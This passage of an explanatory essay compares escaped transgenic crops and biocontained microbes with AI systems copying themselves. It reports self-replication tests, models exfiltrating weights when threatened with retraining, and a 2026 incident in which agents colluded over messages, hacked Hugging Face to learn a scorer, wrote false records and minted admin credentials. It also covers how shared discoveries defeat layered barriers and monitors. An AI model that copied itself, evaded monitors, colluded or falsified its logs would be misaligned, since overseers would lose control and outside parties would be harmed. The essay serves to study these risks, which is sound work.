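The rice was one of several such cases. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* recounts that StarLink, an engineered corn approved only for animals, got into human food in 2000 and cost its developer an estimated $500 million. Aventis had developed StarLink too. In 2013 a farmer found Monsanto's abandoned glyphosate-resistant wheat in an Oregon field, and in 2016 a related type appeared in Washington State, more than a decade after the trials. Nobody has explained either reappearance.

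Outsiders noticed the Malheur grass, the rice and the Oregon wheat before the companies did. Companies usually look for escapes near their trial fields, and these plants had turned up elsewhere. A 2005 audit found that APHIS, the regulator, did not record where all the trial fields were and did not review companies' containment plans. The grass and the wheat stood out because they survived glyphosate, but the rice looked like any other and might have gone unnoticed for longer if a foreign customer hadn't tested for it.

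### What Percy Schmeiser did with his canola

In *Monsanto Canada v. Schmeiser* (2004), the courts found that a Saskatchewan farmer had infringed Monsanto's patent by saving and planting canola seed that he knew or should have known was resistant to Monsanto's herbicide. People usually cite the case as proof that farmers should fear a lawsuit if they find someone else's patented plant in their fields. They are relying on a popular version in which Monsanto sued the farmer because its canola had blown onto his land.

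In 1997 Percy Schmeiser sprayed glyphosate around power poles beside his canola and noticed that many plants survived. He then sprayed about three acres of the field, and roughly 60 percent of the plants lived, mostly in clumps near the road. His farmhand harvested that part of the field, and Schmeiser stored the seed separately and planted about 1,030 acres with it the next year. Tests showed that 95 to 98 percent of the new crop was resistant.

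The courts did not settle how the first resistant plants arrived. Those plants may well have come from a neighbour's field or a passing truck, but the trial judge found that none of the accidental sources Schmeiser suggested could explain so much nearly pure resistant canola. Schmeiser had saved and planted seed that he knew, or should have known, was resistant. His method was much like Bowman's with the elevator beans.

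Canada's Supreme Court ruled against Percy Schmeiser by five votes to four. It also cancelled the C$19,832 he had been ordered to pay Monsanto, because he hadn't sprayed the 1998 crop with glyphosate and so had earned no more from it than from ordinary canola. The majority stressed that the case was not about a farmer who innocently discovers patented plants on his land. Such a farmer might still be presumed to be using the invention, but he could rebut this by showing, for example, that he had quickly arranged to have the plants removed.

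Schmeiser later found more resistant canola on his land, paid to have it removed and sent Monsanto the bill. The company paid him C$660 in 2008.

### The promise to organic growers

In 2011, without waiting to be sued, the Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association and dozens of others asked a US federal court to declare that Monsanto couldn't enforce its patents against them if its genes reached their crops. Monsanto had filed 144 suits over unlicensed use of its seed between 1997 and 2010. Some of the plaintiffs had stopped growing corn, canola or soybeans, or had paid for tests and buffer strips, partly because they were afraid of being sued.

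Monsanto replied that it did not sue over accidental trace amounts, but it refused to sign a formal promise covering all the growers. The appeals court dismissed the case in 2013. It reasoned that Monsanto's assurance was binding because the company had made it in court and won by relying on it, so the growers had nothing left to fear that a court could remedy. The court took a trace to mean about 1 percent.

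This protects most growers whose crops pick up a little pollen, but the threshold is low. In the first year near Madras, 2.7 percent of the bentgrass seedlings that Zapiola and Mallory-Smith tested carried the gene, though no farmer had selected for it. A grower who exceeds 1 percent by accident has to rely on Monsanto's general policy or argue that he gained nothing from the trait.

The assurance also does not help a grower who loses a sale because of the gene. A 2014 government survey put organic farmers' losses from such contamination since 2011 at $6 million. The figure leaves out the much larger group of conventional growers who sell to buyers that reject engineered crops. Anyone seeking compensation has to prove who let the gene escape and how much it cost them. The rice growers could prove both because one company owned the gene and the fall in price was public.

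### What each barrier leaves open

Biologists would prefer to prevent the escape. In 2004 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the available methods. Its chapter on plants, *Bioconfinement of Plants*, concludes that none of them is likely to be fully effective. The table lists the main methods, with isolation distance for comparison.

| Barrier | What it is meant to stop | How the plant can still spread |
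|---|---|---|
| Isolation distance | Most pollen | Strong wind, spilled seed, farm machinery |
| Three sets of chromosomes, as in many bananas | Fertile pollen and seed | Sterility can vary with the variety and conditions; cuttings still grow |
| Planting only one sex | Seed | "Male" plants sometimes set seed; nurseries mix up the sexes |
| Putting the gene in the chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that capture light | Spread by pollen, in most crops | Seed still carries the gene; most conifers pass chloroplasts on through pollen |
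| Sterile seed (a GURT) | Pollen and seed | Treatment misses some seeds; the plant silences the lethal gene |
| Dependence on a supplied nutrient | Survival outside the site | The nutrient occurs elsewhere; pollen can still carry the gene away |

Sterility alone would not have contained the bentgrass, which also spreads by its stems. Some sterile hybrids creep more vigorously than their fertile relatives. The Council therefore wanted developers to combine barriers with different weaknesses, monitor for escapes, and plan containment before investing heavily in a particular plant. It also found very little data on how well any barrier worked in the field.

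### Escape rates in microbes

Researchers have much better figures for microbes, because a flask holds billions of them. They grow the microbes with the nutrient the cells depend on, move them to a dish without it, and count the colonies that appear. The share of cells that survive is the escape frequency. The US National Institutes of Health uses a standard of fewer than one survivor in 10⁸ cells for exempting a microbe from some physical precautions.

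Making a microbe depend on an ordinary nutrient is a weak barrier, since it may find the nutrient in soil or get it from its neighbours. Two groups avoided this problem in 2015 by engineering bacteria to need a synthetic amino acid, a protein building block that doesn't occur in nature. In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, Rovner and colleagues found no survivors among about 10¹¹ cells deprived of it. This makes an escape rate above about 3 in 10¹¹ unlikely, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no survivors among n cells is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is 3. Kunjapur and colleagues (2021) grew a similar strain for 100 days while gradually reducing its supply of the amino acid, and saw no escape.

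Researchers cannot test trees this way, because they would need 300 million trees with no failures to show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10⁸ escapes.

Even the official standard permits many survivors in a large enough population. A 1,000-litre tank with a billion bacteria per millilitre holds 10¹⁵ cells, so an escape rate of one in 10⁸ would leave 10 million alive after a spill. Most would probably die soon in competition with wild bacteria, but the dish test doesn't measure that. According to George and colleagues, laboratories also differ in test conditions and the lowest rate they can detect, which makes published figures hard to compare.

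### Multiplying two barriers

If one cell in a million gets past each of two barriers, and the barriers fail independently, the chance that a cell gets past both is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹².

In the 1,000-litre tank, adding the second barrier reduces the expected number of survivors from a billion to a thousand. Cai and colleagues (2015) built yeast with two such controls on genes it needs to live. Fewer than one cell in a million escaped each control alone. With both in place, they found no survivors in a test that could have detected a rate of one in 10¹⁰. This is consistent with multiplying the two escape rates, which predicts fewer than one survivor in 10¹², but the test was a hundred times too insensitive to confirm a rate that low.

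The multiplication fails if one event can defeat both barriers. Suppose that a single mutation disables both controls in one cell in a billion. Then the chance of escape is approximately

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹² ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The tank now has about a million survivors, a thousand times as many as before. A third control that the same mutation disables would barely reduce that number, because nearly all the survivors have that mutation.

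Rovner and colleagues ran into this problem after changing three essential genes so that each needed the synthetic amino acid at a point marked by the same three-letter code word. A single mutation in the cell's machinery for reading genes could make it insert a natural amino acid wherever that code word appeared, letting all three genes work without the synthetic one. The researchers found such mutants in earlier strains and deleted the genes that had given rise to them.

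Barriers in the field often fail together for more ordinary reasons. At Madras, the isolation distance and the plan to harvest the seed before it spread both depended on the weather. A careless contractor can plant the wrong seed in the wrong place and also skip the inspection. Anyone who puts several barriers around an AI system that might copy itself has to look for the same kind of weakness, such as one administrator's password that opens all of them.

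It usually helps to combine different kinds of barriers, such as planting sterile plants far from any relatives, because a mutation that restores fertility doesn't change the distance. But barriers that look different may not be independent. Researchers can find out by studying the escapees, as Rovner's team did.

### Why companies still rely on distance

More than twenty years after the Council's report, companies still depend mostly on isolation distances and self-pollinating crops. Some of the reasons are the same as for sterile seed, including cost, the lack of regulatory precedent and the memory of Terminator. George and colleagues add that American universities have little capacity to evaluate the alternatives. Their biosafety committees focus on walls, cabinets and protective clothing, and a researcher who wants to rely on an engineered barrier has to petition the National Institutes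 of Health with extensive data. Journals also reward a new design more than a five-year field trial of an old one.

George and colleagues also observe that past failures mostly caused economic harm, with little sign of widespread damage to health or the environment. That may explain some of the neglect, because a developer pays for the barrier while other people bear much of the cost of an escape. The barrier's value to the developer depends on how much an escape could cost the company. Lowering the chance of a $750 million settlement by one percentage point would be worth $7.5 million, but the same reduction would be worth only $5,000 if the worst outcome were the $500,000 fine that Scotts paid.

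## AI systems that could copy themselves

Engineered bacteria escape when a chance mutation lets them live without a nutrient their designers made them need. An AI system would have to do several quite different jobs to escape:

1. Reach its own weights.
2. Move them off the owner's systems.
3. Obtain computers that can run them.
4. Install and start a working copy.
5. Keep the copy running once people start looking for it.

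To copy itself, a system would have to be able to do all of these, and it would also have to try. Researchers therefore separate ability (whether a system could copy itself) from inclination (whether it would). Most tests measure ability, because the researchers tell the system to make the copy. A criminal could give the same instruction, so ability matters even if no model ever tries on its own.

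### From separate skills to a working copy

RepliBench, the 2025 test by Black and colleagues, measured the skills one at a time. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 15 of its 20 families of tasks. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If p is the chance of success in a single attempt, that means

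1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ > 0.5, or p > 6.7 percent.

A model could therefore meet RepliBench's standard while failing more than nine times in ten. That standard makes sense for an intruder who can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first mistake sets off an alarm. RepliBench also never required a model to use all the skills in a single run.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether models could make complete copies of themselves, though under easy conditions. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight models control of a computer and told them to replicate themselves on it, and neither refused. In ten trials each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so five times. The copy stayed on the same machine, so the models did not have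 to cross a network or find another computer. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program running its own model while trying to fix a fault.

The same team set a harder task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each system had to log in to a second virtual machine with credentials the researchers supplied, transfer its files, work out which software was missing and start the copy. Eleven of 32 systems managed this at least once in ten trials, and the best two did it seven times. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded three times. The team tested only open-weight models because a closed model can't make an independent copy of itself from outside its developer's servers. The copy would still rely on those servers to run the model and would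 stop working if the developer shut them down.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan concluded that AI had crossed a red line for self-replication. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models and found that none had crossed its own red line, although some reasoning models had reached a warning level. The two groups disagree mainly about where to draw the line. The Fudan team drew it at a working copy, while Shanghai AI Lab drew it at intolerable risk, taking into account where a model runs and who or what might cause harm with it. Shanghai AI Lab's definition seems more useful, because system administrators routinely install software on machines they have the password to.

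### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, added a break-in to this kind of test. They told an agent (a model that can use a computer to carry out a task) to break into a named server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The table shows how three releases of Claude did at the main stages.

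| Model and release date | Runs, excluding refusals | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |

All three models could break into these servers almost every time. The later ones did better because they moved a very large file and got the software running much more reliably. Even with so few runs, chance can't plausibly explain the improvement, because the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval is about 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6.

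The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, released seven months later. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33 percent.

All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so it left a working copy in only 15 percent of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model used earlier to calculate copying times, succeeded in 19 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, or 7 percent of the total. Its refusals varied widely, from none of 114 runs at one stage of the experiment to 327 of 421 at another. Refusals like these give little protection against someone who can change the request and try again.

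The most striking result was a chain of copies that began with one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was fully working.

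A successful chain doesn't show that copies would keep multiplying. If each copy makes m attempts and a fraction p of them succeed, the number of copies grows only if

m × p > 1,

which is the same condition as for the seeds that escape a sterilising treatment. At a 33 percent success rate, four attempts per copy would be enough. But in trials where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was only 6 percent, so each copy would need 17 attempts. Defenders don't have to stop every attempt, as long as they keep the average below one new copy for each existing one.

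### What the test made easy

Each server had one simple, deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. A system loose on the internet would have to find a machine it could break into with suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it.

The 81 percent figure is for Claude copying the weights of another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because it had no access to its own. The closed models therefore skipped what would probably be their hardest step, getting their own weights. A well-guarded developer would also make the transfer harder. The Qwen file was about 119 gigabytes and would take some 33 hours to send out at the egress limit of 1 megabyte per second discussed earlier.

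Neither obstacle applies to an open-weight model. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models and data, instead of copying them from the machine where it had started.

### Do models try without instructions?

In several experiments, models tried to copy themselves when they had a reason to. Meinke and colleagues (2024), cited by Air and colleagues, found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models with access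 to a group of computers under operational pressure, more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves.

In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University describe a system that, while working on another task, came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being instructed to. The shutdown test in their 2024 study is much less informative about whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves, because the researchers had added code that responded to the shutdown signal by sending the system an instruction to replicate.

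All these experiments were staged, with the motive built into the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even though its measure of that ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. This is fairly reassuring about the models of that time, because most ordinary tasks give an agent no use for a second copy. Air and colleagues warn that longer tasks could change this. An agent with a month's work is more likely to finish if nobody switches it off, and developers are training models to work for longer without help.

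### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

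OpenAI (2026) described no transfer of model weights and no agent copying itself. The company said it afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution, because on 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to a computer cluster in OpenAI's own research systems. An agent with such access might be able to look for weights, although OpenAI reported no sign that these agents did.

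The agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to improve their test scores. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the events of 7 to 13 July for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, which OpenAI at first thought they had broken in to get. They mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

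Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The distinction matters for understanding the agents but doesn't help much with containment, because an agent that breaks into another company to get a higher score might copy its own weights for an equally narrow reason.

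The agents' behaviour also depended on the circumstances. Some read the messages, judged the attack unethical and declined to join. OpenAI found that adding its ordinary product instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold in the same test. But its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run. Vernon Bowman got a resistant soybean crop by spraying his plants and keeping seed from the survivors. Training that rewards any route to a high score can similarly select for agents good at getting past barriers.

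Other developers' models have behaved similarly. OpenAI disclosed that the UK institute had told it on 3 August about a routine hacking test in which models from OpenAI and another lab sometimes went beyond the permitted scope.

### Staying inside the company

An AI system might not need to escape. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators describes a covert group of agents that keeps running on the AI company's own computers. It could interfere with monitoring and recruit newer models while people kept supplying chips and power. The group would not need to find hardware or move any weights, so an egress limit would not stop it.

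The July agents had already achieved a crude kind of persistence by leaving notes and tools in a shared software store, which new agents used to continue the projects of those that had finished. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had internet access and a message board again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different unreleased model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Farmers have a similar problem when seed spilled from a crop they have cleared comes up the next year.

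In August 2026, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert group of this kind within six months. She also thought the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. That judgement is hard to assess because it depends on a long series of later events in which companies and governments hand more and more work to compromised systems. The forecast about covert groups is easier to believe, given how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

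Better monitoring should help. OpenAI believes that its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they may work less well against a different plan. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small false records of what the agent had done in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the false records could also mislead people who read the transcripts to investigate them.

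### What a closed model would still have to overcome

A leading closed model that tried to escape on its own initiative would face obstacles that the May experiment left out. Air and colleagues point out that it would need to get its weights out of its developer's systems or recreate them, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. They expect these barriers to weaken, because small open-weight models are improving quickly and a capable system might find ways to run with fewer resources. If the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough, it will rise as they improve.

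The July break-in showed how far AI agents had advanced at hacking, one of the abilities relevant to self-copying. According to OpenAI, the agents found and used previously unknown flaws, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. The conditions favoured the agents, since OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, with some safeguards off.

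The agents were taking a hacking test, and nobody had asked them to copy any weights. But the break-in weakens the objection that the May experiment used servers that were easy to break into. In that experiment, Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 29 of the 35 runs in which it took control of the server. There is much less public evidence on whether a model could reach a leading developer's closed weights, find suitable machines on the open internet, or keep a copy running once people were searching for it.

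Air and colleagues trace how developers have made self-replication less prominent in their safety policies. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. In 2024 it made autonomous replication a checkpoint that did not in itself require those safeguards, and its 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

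These changes are defensible because copying does most of its harm in combination with other abilities, especially hacking, which OpenAI still rates separately. But the success rates were rising while the companies made the changes, and a formal threshold would have forced them to decide at some point how to respond.

### Pollen doesn't share what it learns

Plant breeders can estimate how much pollen will cross a given distance, because pollen goes wherever the wind takes it. An AI agent can look for the weakest point in a barrier, try again after a failure and tell other agents what worked. This makes it unreliable to estimate the chance of escape through several barriers by multiplying the chances of getting through each one.

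Suppose that 1,200 pollen grains face two independent barriers, and each grain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past either one. The chance that any grain gets past both is about

1,200 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0012,

or roughly 1 in 830. Now suppose that 1,200 agents face barriers with the same odds, and that an agent which finds a way through tells the rest. The chance that at least one agent gets past the first barrier is

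1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

All 1,200 can then work on the second, so the chance of getting past both is about 0.70 × 0.70, or 49 percent. The odds are invented, but the July agents did share discoveries this way. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others to use.

OpenAI argues that with several independent controls, a group of agents would have to get around all of them at once. In July, however, the agents got past one obstacle at a time over several days and kept what they had gained. Extra barriers work best when someone notices the first breach and closes it before the agents reach the next barrier. Preventing agents from communicating would also help, since each would have to start from the beginning.

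### Chips can be watched, but open weights are everywhere

An escaped model still needs computers to run on. The largest models need many data-centre chips, and the companies that own those chips know who is renting them. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a self-copying system, such as large file transfers, unusual use of chips and new programs for running models.

The same signs are common in legitimate AI work, so they are harder to interpret than an unlicensed orchard. Copying can also be faster than detection. Each copy in the May test took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to discover an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. Smaller models are also cheap to run. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single chip, which Air and colleagues say costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. An agent that could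 earn or steal that much might be able to rent a computer without breaking into one.

Monitoring large data centres is therefore most useful against copies of the largest models. It is much less useful against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with instructions to spread. Someone could do this without stealing any weights, even if the model had no tendency to escape on its own. Removing the copies could be as tedious as removing escaped bentgrass, since each one has to be found separately and any that are missed can spread again.

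A closed model could also substitute an open one for itself, roughly as Opus 4.6 did when it installed Qwen's weights in the May test. The substitute would be less capable, but it could keep following the same instructions after the developer shut down the original. Guarding closed weights can't prevent this, so the developer also has to control which other computers its agents can use.

### Who made the copy?

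In *Bowman*, the Supreme Court held the farmer responsible for copying because he had controlled it, and left open what would happen if an item copied itself outside its buyer's control. A self-copying AI agent would raise that question directly. But someone who instructs a model to spread is in a similar position to the farmer. That person chooses the model and starts the process, so he could hardly blame the software for doing what he asked.

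Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer gives an agent an ordinary job and later learns that it copied itself to finish the work. If the customer did not want the copy and had no reason to expect it, a test based on control would favor holding the developer responsible, since the developer trained the agent and may have been able to monitor it. The customer could still be responsible under that test if he had removed the agent's safeguards or ignored warnings. Someone who merely finds a copy on his server has a good claim to innocence, but that claim weakens if he keeps using the copy, as Percy Schmeiser did with the resistant canola.

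*Bowman* doesn't settle who pays for the harm, however, because it concerned patent infringement, and model weights may not be covered by a patent or copyright. A stranger harmed by a copy would more likely sue for negligence. He would generally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer could not avoid the claim just by pointing out that the agent acted on its own, because the claim would be about how the developer had trained, tested and contained it.

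The July break-in shows which facts could decide such a claim. OpenAI's published chronology would help a claimant, since staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI could answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that the people leading its response did not yet understand what the earlier signs meant. Even a clear ruling on these facts would leave some questions about self-made copies open, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers.

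If a copy ran elsewhere for months, it would be harder to prove who was responsible for the harm it caused, a problem the rice growers who sued Bayer did not have. Other people might retrain the copy or give it new instructions, and the original developer could cite each change as a reason to deny causing the harm.

Laws written for commercial products may also miss models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the July breach. Two members of the US Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That ability could have helped against the July agents,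 which ran on OpenAI's computers, but it would do little about a copy running on someone else's.

Someone would still have to find and shut down such copies, and a court award for past damage might not pay for that. In Malheur County, landowners were left to remove escaped bentgrass they had never planted. The owners of infected servers could likewise be left to remove the copies, especially if nobody could prove which developer's model had spread.
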